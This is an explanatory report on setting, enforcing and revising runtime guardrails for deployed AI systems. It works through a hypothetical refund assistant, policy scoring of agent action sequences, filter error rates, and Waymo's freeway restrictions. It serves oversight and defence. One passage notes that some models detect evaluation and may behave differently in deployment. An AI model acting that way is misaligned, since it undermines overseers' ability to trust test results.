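# Guardrail governance for deployed AI systems: setting, monitoring and revising operating boundaries

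## What guardrail governance is and why approval before launch is not enough

Guardrail governance means keeping an AI system within set limits after an organisation deploys it. The organisation decides what the system may do, builds checks to enforce those decisions, measures what happens, and changes the limits when the results justify it. This applies both to systems that only produce text and to agents, which also take actions such as running software or making payments. It replaces the simpler habit of testing a system and approving it once. *Who judges the judges?* (2026), which proposes a tool for monitoring language models in production, describes that habit as compliance that firms declare at deployment and never re-evaluate. Designs for runtime checks were in print in 2025, and US bank regulators have asked for continuing checks on models since 2011, so the paper overstates its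 case when it says that no existing framework works at runtime.

Here, a policy means the written rules on what a system may and may not do, and on who may change those rules. The operating boundary is the set of limits on the system's uses, actions, operating conditions and error rates. The developer is the organisation that builds a model or system, and the deployer is the one that puts it to use. Monitoring is any repeated measurement after deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) adopted a similar definition for the US standards institute NIST.

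People use "guardrail" in different senses. In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski use it narrowly, for filters that prevent certain AI outputs, such as keyword blocks, detectors for threats and hate speech, and restrictions on what users may ask. Others use it for any limit, including a rule that a manager must sign off on large payments. This report uses the narrow sense but extends it to actions as well as text. A guardrail is a technical check that allows, blocks, delays, reroutes or escalates what an AI system does while it is running. The limits themselves are called the operating boundary. Burt and colleagues work for an AI governance company and have an interest in concluding that filters are not enough, but their reason is sound. A filter has to run on every use, so it must be fast and use little compute, and a filter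 that simple will pass bad financial advice that contains no forbidden word.

A written operating boundary can also differ from what the system is able to do. *The Two Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of an agent with tools for sending email, querying a database and browsing the web. The browsing tool can send data out of the organisation, and nothing prevents this if no rule covers it. Such a gap can open without any change to the policy, because different teams maintain the rules and the capabilities on different timetables, and an agent may find new patterns of action while it runs.

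### The refund assistant

An invented example, a retailer's refund assistant, illustrates these terms with numbers. The assistant runs on a language model from an outside developer. It decides 100,000 refund requests a month and may refund up to $200 per request without involving a person. At launch, 1% of its decisions, or 1,000 a month, are wrong. That 1% is the baseline, the measured performance against which the retailer compares later months. The retailer tolerates 2%, or 2,000 wrong decisions a month. Fraudulent requests make up 0.2% of the total, or 200 a month.

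The assistant could pay all 200 fraudulent claims and still stay well within the retailer's overall error limit. Those mistakes would come to 0.2% of all decisions, a tenth of what the retailer tolerates.

The example deliberately uses a low fraud rate, with 200 bad claims a month. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge* (2026) cites an industry estimate that about 14% of all retail returns are fraudulent, which would mean 14,000 bad claims a month. The lower rate makes the example more useful for settings where harm is rare and therefore hard to measure.

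### The fast loop and the slow loop

Governing the assistant involves two processes that run side by side at very different speeds.

The fast loop applies the present rules to each request or action. Say a customer wants $150 back for a set of sheets and attaches a photograph of a tear. The assistant proposes a refund. Before any money moves, a guardrail checks that the amount is under $200, that the order exists and that nobody has already refunded it. The proposal passes, so the payment goes through and the system records it. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (2025) describes the same sequence in general terms. Software checks every requested action against the active policies before execution. If an action falls outside them, the software rejects it, logs the rejection and escalates the case. All of this takes seconds,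 and nobody evaluates the rules themselves along the way.

Checks on agents may need to consider earlier actions as well as the latest one. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues for policies that cover an agent's whole execution path, meaning the series of steps it takes. Reading a customer's file and sending an email are each harmless alone, but an agent that reads the file and then sends an email may be leaking data. The paper offers no implementation or experiment, so it supports the logic of such checks but doesn't show how well they work.

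In the slow loop, people use the results to change the rules. Suppose the sheets come back to the warehouse untorn. One such case doesn't justify changing the rules, but if staff find dozens, mostly from new accounts with a photograph as the only evidence, they may decide that a person should review such claims. They write the new rule, rerun past cases under it to see what would happen (a replay test), get approval and install it. The fast loop then applies the rule from the next request onward.

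The slow loop passes the fast loop a numbered version of the rules, including the thresholds at which a check blocks something or raises an alarm. The fast loop sends back evidence: the request, the decision, the version of the rules in force, any override by staff, and later the outcome, such as a warehouse inspection or a complaint. Staff reviewing a bad month need the version number to tell whether the old rule or the new one produced the errors, and they need the outcomes to see what followed from the assistant's decisions.

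*AI Governance Control Stack for Operational Stability* (2026) argues that monitoring is insufficient unless an organisation ties it to its governance processes. A dashboard has no effect if nobody has the authority to act on it. The same paper calls for every update to a model, prompt, document-retrieval system or policy to pass evaluation tests, receive approval and have its monitoring confirmed as ready before it goes live. *Trustworthy Orchestration* calls for policies that staff can change without restarting the system, and for time-limited exceptions. This is compatible with those checks, because a retailer can spend a fortnight deciding on a rule and then install it in a minute.

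### What a launch test leaves out

Even a good launch test may not reduce the need for the slow loop, because there are several reasons to expect the assistant to behave differently in use than it did in the test.

Approval before launch is not enough partly because language models can give different outputs for the same input. Some of this variation is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each next word. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable word, so the output should be the same every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that one model gave 80 different answers when it received the same prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens (word fragments), after which 992 placed Feynman's birth in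 "Queens, New York" and eight in "New York City". The answers varied because a server processes requests in batches, and the batch size depends on how busy the server is. A different batch size changes the order of the arithmetic and therefore the rounding. The company's modified software made all 1,000 answers identical but ran more slowly, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a separate timing test.

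Some differences between runs are harmless, such as answering "Queens" in one and "New York City" in another, but it matters if a customer's refund depends on the run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, five times on each task, with temperature at zero wherever the model allowed it. One set of tasks simulated airline customer service, with refunds, cancellations and changes to bookings. Outcome consistency on each task was scored as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds, and then averaged over tasks. An agent that succeeds in all five runs or fails in all five scores 1, while four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04. Consistency was low for every model, and larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones. The newest models broke far fewer rules than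 older ones, but wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

The way testers report results can hide an agent's unreliability. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) contrasts measuring whether an agent succeeds at least once in several attempts with measuring whether it succeeds every time. If an agent has an independent 90% chance of success on each run, it has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once in five runs but only a 59% chance of succeeding in all five. A retailer whose customers each get a single decision should care about the runs that fail, and testers learn little about those failures by trying each case once.

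Rare cases cause a different problem. If the retailer tests the assistant on 1,000 past requests drawn at random, it can expect about two to be fraudulent, and there is roughly a one-in-seven chance that none are. The test may estimate the overall error rate fairly well but provide almost no information about how the assistant handles fraud. Testers can add fraud cases, but only of kinds they already know.

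New kinds of fraud can appear after a system launches. Modern Retail describes a claim to the bedding company Boll & Branch that included photographs of torn sheets. The tear did not look like frayed cotton, and one image carried an AI watermark. Staff asked for a video call, and the customer never replied. Fraudsters also use language models to write angry messages tailored to get customer-service systems to approve their claims. It is unclear how common these tactics are. The head of a fraud-prevention firm told Modern Retail that fake images had gone from one or two cases to a daily occurrence across the firm's merchants, but the firm sells protection against such fraud. The bag maker Bogg sees a couple of cases a month.

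A Chinese court case shows that a limit on refund amounts can work badly against such fraud. *AI“图”谋不轨乱象频发，电商售后如何堵住漏洞？* (肖, 2026), an article in *Workers' Daily*, reports the conviction of a man in Hunan who used AI to fake pictures of rotting durian and other expensive fruit. He obtained refunds on more than 100 orders and resold the fruit. The goods were worth a little over 16,000 yuan in total, or around 160 yuan an order, a small fraction of the refund assistant's $200 limit. Wu Shenkuo, a law professor quoted in the article, recommends letting the system make the first decision on ordinary small claims and sending frequent refunders, new accounts and large orders to a person. Of these three groups, the assistant's limit at launch catches only the large orders.

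The system changes too, sometimes without any decision by the deployer. The developer may release a new version of the model, or another supplier may rename a field in the order database. Rao and colleagues report that participants in NIST's workshops named the pace of vendors' releases as an obstacle to monitoring. It is hard to predict which changes will do damage. Rabanser and colleagues altered data formats and the names of tool parameters and found that most models still performed well, though the researchers caution that they tested only some of the changes agents meet in practice. Some models' performance fell considerably more when the researchers reworded instructions without changing their meaning, as when a customer writes "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription".

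Finally, tests are artificial and can contain mistakes. The airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used come from a benchmark in which earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of 50 tasks, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. When the team kept only the 26 sound tasks, measured accuracy rose across the board. Some models can also detect that they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use. *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé, 2026) advises governments to preserve their capacity to adapt, because behaviour in controlled evaluations does not always predict behaviour after deployment, and the same advice applies to a retailer.

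Launch tests are still worth running. The refund assistant's 1% comes from one, and without it the retailer would have no baseline for later months. Some errors would also do too much harm if they were first discovered in production. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), written for large banks, treats validation before first use as the general practice. When an urgent business need requires using a model sooner, it suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

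### Where the idea comes from

The slow loop is an old idea from manufacturing quality control, where it is called plan-do-check-act: plan a change, carry it out, check the result, and act on what the check showed. Moen's *Foundation and History of the PDSA Cycle* traces it from a cycle that Walter Shewhart published in 1939, through W. Edwards Deming's "wheel" of 1950, to the Japanese plan-do-check-act of 1951. According to Moen and Norman's *Circling Back*, Shewhart started from the sequence of specification, production and inspection. Deming's later versions, from 1986 to 1993, replaced "check" with "study".

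Software engineers built a similar cycle into their daily work. By 2008 the field was converging on DevOps, which combines writing software with testing and running it, and MLOps later did the same for machine-learning models. Rao and colleagues think these tools cover only a small part of what advanced AI systems need.

Banks faced the problem with statistical models, such as those that estimate credit losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve asked them for "effective challenge" of their models, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get changes made. The matching bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2011) listed ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis as parts of validation, and noted that using a model is also a chance to test it.

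NIST's voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), now being revised, applied this thinking to AI in general. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions. "Govern" covers policies, roles and accountability, "map" covers the context and its risks, "measure" covers testing and tracking those risks, and "manage" covers responding to them. Organisations may carry out these functions in almost any order, provided they keep returning to them. The framework calls for tests before deployment and regularly during operation. It also calls for plans that include ways to appeal or override the system's decisions, respond to incidents, control changes and retire the system. The EU's AI Act likewise requires risk management throughout the life of high-risk systems.

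The Federal Reserve and its fellow bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance in April 2026. The new guidance keeps ongoing monitoring and outcomes analysis, and says that a bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild a model whose performance is persistently outside the bank's thresholds. The regulators also ask banks to monitor models bought from vendors, even when the vendor withholds the code and data. But they left generative and agentic AI out of scope because they considered it too new and changing too fast. A bank that deployed something like the refund assistant would have to work out the controls for itself.

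## Setting the boundary: from a written rule to a measurable limit

The retailer's managers will probably start with rules such as "be careful with the company's money" and "treat customers fairly". A programmer cannot tell from these rules what to block, nor can an analyst tell what to count. Setting the boundary means turning them into limits that somebody can check.

### Kinds of limit

The most familiar limits are on content. The retailer may forbid the assistant from insulting customers, giving legal advice or revealing another customer's address. A program can detect a card number by its format, but detecting legal advice takes a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories), and someone has to decide how strict to make it.

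Limits on actions and data matter more once a system can act. The assistant has to read the order a customer asks about, but it does not need to read the payroll or change a delivery address, so the retailer can withhold those permissions. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* counts this as genuine enforcement, since an agent without email access cannot send email. An instruction in the prompt only makes a forbidden email less likely.

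A cap on each payment does not limit the total. At $200 a request and 100,000 requests a month, the assistant could in principle pay out $20 million a month without breaking its limit. The cap also would not have stopped the man in Hunan who collected more than 100 small refunds on fruit. The retailer needs caps over time as well, perhaps $500 per customer per month, plus a daily total low enough that an overnight fault cannot cause ruinous losses.

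Conditions of use restrict where and when a system may run. The refund assistant might handle only the languages in which the retailer tested it, and only while the order database is responding. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) make the same point about robots in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*: an action that is fine in simulation may be unsafe on a real machine, or may need approval when people are nearby. Their design keeps a separate profile of limits for each setting, so staff can change the limits without rebuilding the agent. Conditions can also change partway through a task. In simulations of such changes, the agent carried on unsafely in 100% of cases without the team's system and in about 22% with it.

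The retailer's tolerated error rate is 2%, but a single overall rate can hide a much higher rate for some customers. Suppose 5,000 of the month's 100,000 requests are in Spanish, and the assistant gets 300 of them wrong. If it gets 700 of the other 95,000 wrong, the overall error rate is 1%, which matches the baseline and is half of what the retailer tolerates. But the error rate for Spanish requests is 6%, about eight times the rate for the others. The overall rate also combines errors that harm different people, because the retailer loses when the assistant pays a bad claim and the customer loses when it refuses a good one. It makes sense to set separate limits for wrongful payments and wrongful refusals, for each sizeable group of customers, and for fraud, which is too rare to affect the overall rate much.

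Finally, the retailer can require a person's approval at certain points, such as for any refund above $200. If 3,000 further requests a month exceed $200 and each takes five minutes to review, the reviews will take 250 hours a month, or about one and a half full-time employees. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* adds that a reviewer who has too much context to read under time pressure may approve everything, and that approving the last step does not show whether the agent broke a rule earlier. Approval points work best when there are few of them and the reviewer can see the steps that led to each request.

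### From an aim to a control

Standards give limited help with choosing among these limits. ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, and NIST's framework describe how an organisation should manage its risks, and an organisation can follow them while its agent still lacks any useful check at run time. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a five-step method for getting from one to the other:

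1. Extract the aim from the standard or the organisation's own policy.
2. Rewrite it as a control with seven parts: who acts, what kind of action, what the action affects, the condition that must hold, the decision (such as allow, deny or escalate), the evidence to keep, and the person accountable.
3. Score how well software could enforce the control at run time.
4. Assign it to one or more layers: governance (ownership, thresholds and exceptions), design (the tools and permissions the agent gets), run time (checks on each action) or assurance (audits, incident reviews and monitoring). Ambiguous or high-impact decisions go to a person by default.
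5. Confirm that the control has both a form of evidence and an owner.

Step three scores rules on six criteria. A rule suits run-time enforcement if the harm must be prevented before the action happens, software can observe the relevant facts beforehand, the rule is clear-cut, applying it takes little social or ethical judgment, mistakes are hard to undo, and the logs show clearly what the control did. Koch also asks whether the organisation can tolerate the interruption.

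Here is how two of the retailer's rules look after step two.

| Part of the control | "Never refund the same item twice" | "Treat customers fairly" |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The refund assistant | The refund assistant |
| Action | Issuing a refund | Every decision, and arguably the tone of every message |
| What it affects | The retailer's payment account | Each customer, compared with other customers |
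| Condition | The order record lists the item as paid for and not yet refunded | No agreed condition |
| Decision | Allow or deny | Unclear, since denying a refund may itself be unfair |
| Evidence | A log entry with the order lookup and the rule's version | A comparison across thousands of decisions |
| Owner | Head of payments | Nobody obvious |

The rule on duplicate refunds passes because software can read the order record before any money moves, nobody has to exercise judgment, and a fraudster is unlikely to give the money back. The written condition has to refer to items rather than orders, because a customer may return sheets one week and a lamp from the same order the next. If a customer opens two chats at once, both checks may read the record before either refund is recorded, so the payment system also has to lock the item while a refund is in progress.

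The rule "Treat customers fairly" fails nearly every criterion. A single refund decision provides almost no evidence about fairness, which can be judged only by comparing many decisions. People also disagree about what to compare. The retailer could aim for equal approval rates across groups or for equal error rates, but these aims can conflict. If one group files a larger share of invalid claims, the assistant can equalise approval rates only by getting some decisions wrong.

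A rule that fails the test can still be kept and applied in other ways. Koch's own example is a purchasing agent. The rules that only approved vendors may receive orders and that a person must approve purchases above €5,000 score high. A rule that supplier rankings should stay fair, explainable and contestable scores low, and Koch handles it through the design of the ranking, periodic audits and human review of exceptions. The retailer can likewise withhold customers' names and neighbourhoods from the assistant when a decision does not depend on them, compare error rates between groups every month, and let customers appeal to a person. The monthly comparison would then show the 6% error rate for requests in Spanish, which no check on an individual payment could have found.

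Teams may be tempted to skip this step and enforce whatever is easy to check. Koch warns against narrowing a broad requirement into a misleading rule of thumb. A retailer that defined fairness as giving all customers the same reply time could enforce that rule perfectly and still treat customers unfairly.

Koch offers the method as a design aid and has not tested it on a real deployment, so we don't know, for example, whether two teams would assign the same rule to the same layer. I still expect much of the value to come from step two, because filling in seven parts quickly exposes a vague rule, whatever score it gets.

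### Rules that cover a sequence of actions

A control of this kind usually covers one action at a time, whereas *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* proposes rules that cover an agent's whole sequence of actions. Ordinary access control cannot do this, so it cannot distinguish a leak from normal work when an agent is allowed both to read customer files and to send email.

The paper defines a policy as a function that scores the next step in the light of everything before it:

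*p* = π(*A*, *P*, *s*, Σ), where 0 ≤ *p* ≤ 1

*A* is the agent, together with registered details such as its purpose and owner. *P* is the path so far, which lists the type, input and output of each completed step. *s* is the agent's proposed next step, whose output nobody knows yet. Σ (sigma) holds facts shared across all the organisation's agents, such as which of them have opened which kinds of data. The result *p* is the probability that taking the step would violate the policy. The function must be deterministic (the same inputs always give the same score) so that an auditor can reproduce the decision. Access control is a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action and always returns 0 or 1.

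One of the paper's examples is a policy against data leaks. The organisation gives each data source a sensitivity level. If the proposed step sends data outside the organisation, its score is the highest level the agent has accessed so far, divided by the top of the scale. Otherwise the score is zero. Say the retailer uses a scale from 0 to 5, with order status at 1 and saved payment details at 4. An email to a courier scores 0.2 if the agent has read only the order status, and 0.8 if it has also read the payment details. The retailer might allow the email at 0.2 but hold it for human review at 0.8.

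One weakness of this policy is that it ignores what the email contains. A message telling the courier that a parcel is late scores 0.8 if the agent opened the payment details earlier. The retailer would accept some needless interruptions in return for protection against leaks that a text filter would miss, such as those where the agent had paraphrased the data.

The refund assistant also needs the shared information in Σ, because the fruit fraudster's hundredth claim could arrive in a new conversation with nothing suspicious on its path. A monthly cap per customer works only if the total is stored where every conversation can access it. According to the paper, most policies can be checked without rereading the whole path, using a few running values such as the highest sensitivity so far, the number of steps and whether a person has approved.

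When several policies apply to a step, the paper combines their scores into the probability that the step violates at least one of them, calculated as one minus the product of the (1 − *p*) terms, where *p* is each policy's score. Ten policies that each give a score of 0.05 produce a combined score of 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40, which may be enough to stop an action that no single policy would stop. The formula is correct only if the violations are independent of one another. If all ten policies check for the same leak, the formula counts one suspected leak ten times. The paper acknowledges that policies can interact badly, and recommends only logging new policies' scores at first, before letting them block anything.

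The paper describes a product from Kyvvu, a company where at least two of the paper's three authors work, and reports no experiments or measurements of the product's performance. According to the paper, the product's scores currently indicate how serious a concern is. Nobody has calibrated them against actual violations, so a score of 0.8 does not yet mean that four in five such emails would break the rule.

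### Error budgets

A tolerance of 2% is awkward to use mid-month, because a percentage doesn't show how much room is left. Teams that run software services deal with this by keeping an error budget. A service with a 99.9% availability target may be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month, and the team tracks how many of those minutes it has used. For the refund assistant, 2% of 100,000 decisions gives a budget of 2,000 errors a month.

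Suppose staff check a sample and estimate that the assistant made 1,200 errors in the first ten days of a thirty-day month. At an even pace, it would have used a third of the budget by then, or about 667 errors. It is making errors at 1.8 times the sustainable pace (1,200 ÷ 667). If nothing changes, it will use up the budget during day 17 and finish the month with 3,600 errors, a rate of 3.6%.

The retailer has roughly a day and a half to fix the problem. At the 1% baseline, the assistant makes about 33 errors a day. If it returned to that rate at once, it would make 667 more errors over the remaining twenty days and finish with 1,867, just inside the budget. Each day of delay at the current rate would add about 87 errors to that total.

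These figures assume that requests arrive evenly. If half the month's requests came in the first ten days, for instance after a holiday, the budget for that period would be 1,000 errors, and the assistant would be making errors at only 1.2 times the sustainable pace. It is safer to calculate the allowance from the number of decisions than from the number of days elapsed.

To justify the size of a budget, the retailer has to compare the cost of errors with the cost of avoiding them. If an average error costs $50, and cutting the rate from 2% to 1% would require staff to review 20,000 more claims at $3 each, the retailer would spend $60,000 to avoid $50,000 of errors, which supports staying at 2%. But the $50 has to include what customers lose when the assistant wrongly refuses them. That loss appears in the retailer's accounts only if the customer complains or leaves, so a retailer that counts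 only its recorded costs will tend to set the budget for wrongful refusals too high.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* applies a violation budget to a whole fleet of agents. It proposes getting as much useful work as possible from the fleet while keeping the expected number of tasks that violate a policy below a limit *B*. Including useful work in the goal is sensible, because an organisation could meet any limit on violations by blocking every task. However, the basic version counts missing paperwork the same as a data leak. The paper notes in a footnote that a weight for each type of violation could easily be added. Most organisations would need these weights. The paper also leaves open which tasks to stop once the budget runs out.

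### Limits that allow no exceptions

An error budget treats all errors as interchangeable, but some are too serious to allow even once. The limit should be zero for actions such as emailing one customer's payment details to another, which the retailer couldn't justify by pointing to a monthly allowance.

A limit of zero needs a different justification from a budget. Even one breach should be unacceptable, because the harm is grave or irreversible or because the law forbids the action outright. Legitimate work should also almost never require the action, or the ban itself will do damage. "Never send payment details to an outside address" meets both conditions. "Never refund an item that the customer hasn't sent back" fails the second, because it would deny a refund to everyone whose parcel got lost in the post.

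The retailer's limit is zero, but some violations may still occur. In 1,000 randomised simulation trials, the system that Qin and colleagues built intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions and missed about one in 26. Where possible, it is better to make an action unavailable than to rely on catching it. An assistant has far fewer ways to break the rule if its email tool can write only to the address on the order and it never sees full card numbers. Koch similarly argues that a list of approved vendors is much easier to enforce if a purchasing agent starts with only purchasing tools and limited credentials.

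The two types of limit also call for different responses. A wrong refund adds to a count that matters only if it rises too fast, but a single breach of a zero limit should start an investigation, however good the month's overall figures are.

### Operational design domains and the Waymo case

Driverless cars are probably the clearest public example of limits by condition of use. An automated car's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its maker designed it to drive, such as particular areas, types of road, speeds and weather. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004*, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approved a larger domain for the company's robotaxis on 21 November 2025, including areas such as San Diego and Sacramento. Waymo then asked a second regulator, the state's Public Utilities Commission, to approve an updated passenger safety plan for the larger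 domain.

Waymo began offering public rides on freeways that same month. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones six times in April. The company restricted freeway driving while it worked on mitigations. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again. In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles, which meant updating their software. A filing with NHTSA (2026) shows that the update began on 16 June and that cars first returned to freeways on 25 June. Public freeway rides resumed in late July, according to Holt's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026).

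Closed-lane incidents continued after the fix. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports, from the company's later recall documents, eight more between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. Three cars entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. (News reports disagree about the exact dates.) On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order covers both the deployment and driverless-testing permits. A DMV spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the incidents had come after the restrictions and corrective actions of May.

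Waymo also paused freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, its other freeway markets, where the California DMV has no authority. *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that the company wanted to evaluate its performance and planned to keep testing on highways with a trained specialist in the car. Rides on city streets continued.

Koch's criteria help explain why both the regulator and the company fell back on such a blunt limit. A car's map shows whether a route uses a freeway, so "no freeways" can be enforced before the trip begins. "No closed lanes" depends on the car recognising signs and cones as it reaches them, which it had failed to do. The blunt limit works, but it also rules out many trips through open lanes.

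In this case, the regulator also declined to allow a certain number of errors, even for a company reporting a good overall safety record. Waymo says that the closed-lane incidents, eleven in about six weeks, caused no collisions or injuries, and Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* cites the company's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The DMV's reasoning rested on the workers and equipment in those zones, and an average over all driving is a poor measure of the danger to a road crew when a car enters its lane at speed. I find the DMV's position persuasive for that reason, although if Waymo's figures are right, some passengers who switch to human drivers will be worse off.

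At the end of November the freeway restriction was still in place. The new recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo had no software fix for closed lanes, so keeping the cars off freeways was the interim remedy. A second recall covered cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand, and Waymo had a fix for that before it filed the notice. To get the freeway restriction lifted, Waymo has to show the DMV that its cars reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV has given no timetable.

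## Enforcing the boundary: where checks sit and how strict to make them

The refund assistant's checks, like Waymo's, depend on which facts are available and when. Where a check sits determines what information it can use, what it can still prevent and how many resources it needs.

### One claim, five checks

An input filter reads the $150 claim for torn sheets, including its photograph, before the assistant does, and can block the claim or send it elsewhere. It might pick up a threat or an AI watermark on the image, but it has no information about what the assistant will decide. Small filters on local hardware add little delay. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) measured averages of roughly 20 to 85 milliseconds for several designs. The expense comes from running the filter on all 100,000 requests. Filters may also have to cover more than the customer's own words. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude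 switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company checks everything its Claude Fable models read, including files and search results, so text that a user never typed can trigger a block.

The permission check comes next, when the assistant proposes a refund. It uses the amount, the order and the retailer's records, and ignores the wording of the claim. A database lookup takes milliseconds and costs almost nothing, and a failed check stops the payment. But the lookup can't show whether the tear is real, so a faked claim for $150 on a genuine order passes.

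A person can examine the photograph, look up the customer's earlier claims and ask for a video call, as Boll & Branch's staff did. At $3 and five minutes a claim, having people approve all 100,000 requests would cost $300,000 a month, and a customer who writes at midnight would wait until morning. The retailer can afford human approval for only a small share of claims, so other checks have to select them.

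An output filter checks the assistant's reply before the customer sees it, and can catch another customer's address or a promise that the retailer never authorised. If the filter runs only on the complete reply, the customer has to wait for it. If it runs as the words appear, it may have to cut the reply off midway. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes how Anthropic's system can then keep the text already sent and have a second model continue from that point. With an agent, the order of events matters too, because a filter on the reply can't stop the $150 payment if it has already gone through.

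Finally, a review of the whole session covers every message and action, and perhaps the customer's earlier sessions, so it can apply rules about sequences of actions. It usually runs afterwards, when it can freeze an account or alert staff but can't stop the first bad payment. It also requires the organisation to store conversations, which reduces privacy somewhat. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that run across many requests. Stopping a system after a review takes more time. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a tool for the company's research computers that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The refund assistant would decide only one or two more claims in 35 seconds, but staff might need hours to decide to intervene.

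Each extra check adds false flags, which are harmless requests that it stops. If five checks each independently stop 1% of harmless requests, together they stop 4.9%. Extra checks reduce misses, the harmful requests that get through, only to the extent that they catch requests the other checks miss. Two filters trained on the same examples will probably miss many of the same harmful requests.

### Fixed classifiers and models that read the policy

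Many filters are classifiers trained to apply a fixed policy. People label thousands of examples as acceptable or unacceptable, and the classifier learns from those labels without ever receiving the policy itself. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, free guard models from Meta and Google, come with built-in definitions of unsafe content, as OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* notes. Such classifiers can be fast, cheap and accurate, but changing the policy means retraining them. When Anthropic wanted one of its models to answer more harmless biology questions, it rewrote the classifier's rules, consulted experts, produced new training data, and retrained and retested the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that rewriting the rules alone took "several weeks".

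OpenAI took a different approach with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that anyone can download. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that the model receives a written policy together with the content to judge, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. If the retailer decides that a person should review any claim that threatens bad publicity, staff can add a sentence to the policy, and the model can apply it to the next claim without retraining. They should still run a replay test first, because the new sentence may change verdicts on claims it was not meant to affect. The model handles only text, so it could not inspect the photograph of the sheets.

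This flexibility reduces accuracy and requires more computing. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model received several policies at once and classified 46.3% of test items correctly under every one. OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%, and its internal policy-reading tool, Safety Reasoner, scored 52.2%. Because an item counts only if the model is right under every policy, a model that was right 86% of the time on each of five policies would score only about 47%. On two public moderation tests, the larger model had F1 scores of 82.9% and 79.3%. (F1 combines the share of harmful items that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct.) OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better. It also warns that the model's written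 reasoning may misstate the policy, so staff shouldn't treat it as a reliable record of why a claim failed.

OpenAI says the larger model runs on a single H100, a data-centre chip, and recommends the smaller one where speed matters. In some of OpenAI's own launches, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing. The company saves time and money by running a small classifier first and sending Safety Reasoner only the content that classifier flags. Sometimes it also runs the slower review in the background while the user reads the reply.

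The retailer's choice depends mainly on how settled a rule is. Staff who notice a new kind of fraudulent message may have only a few dozen examples, too few to train a classifier, but they can describe the pattern in a paragraph. Once the rule has been in place for a year and reviewers have labelled thousands of claims, a trained classifier will probably be cheaper and more accurate.

Both kinds of filter work poorly when the facts they need are missing from the text. *From Evaluation to Guardrails* (Pakzad, 2026) describes tests of guardrails on answers to refugees and asylum seekers. Guardrails without search tools often approved answers they could not verify, such as a referral to an organisation that might not exist. In a demonstration with 35 participants, verdicts with and without web search agreed 90% of the time. Some of the changes that came with search were useful, and in one case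 it exposed a factual error that the guardrail without search had missed. But models with access to tools did not always use them. One averaged 4.1 tool calls per run and another only 0.2. For the refund assistant, the order history and the warehouse's inspection records would probably help more than web search.

### Published error rates

Developers report false flags under several names, including over-refusal and false positive rate. Published rates range from about one in 2,000 harmless items to more than one in four.

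*Exstill* (2026) compared its own guard with four public ones on benchmarks in six languages. Its guard flagged 9.8% of harmless items, while gpt-oss-safeguard and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. *PGuard* (2026) tested its guards on ordinary traffic and on harmless prompts that look dangerous. Anthropic's figures come from conversations with Claude. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced a system that blocks help with weapons of mass destruction, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) described its successor.

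| Guard | Harmless or ordinary material tested | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard, in *Exstill* | Harmless benchmark items | 17.8–29.2% |
| *PGuard*, several versions | Harmless prompts that look dangerous | 6.1–15.4% |
| *PGuard*, same versions | Ordinary text queries | 3.7–5.1% |
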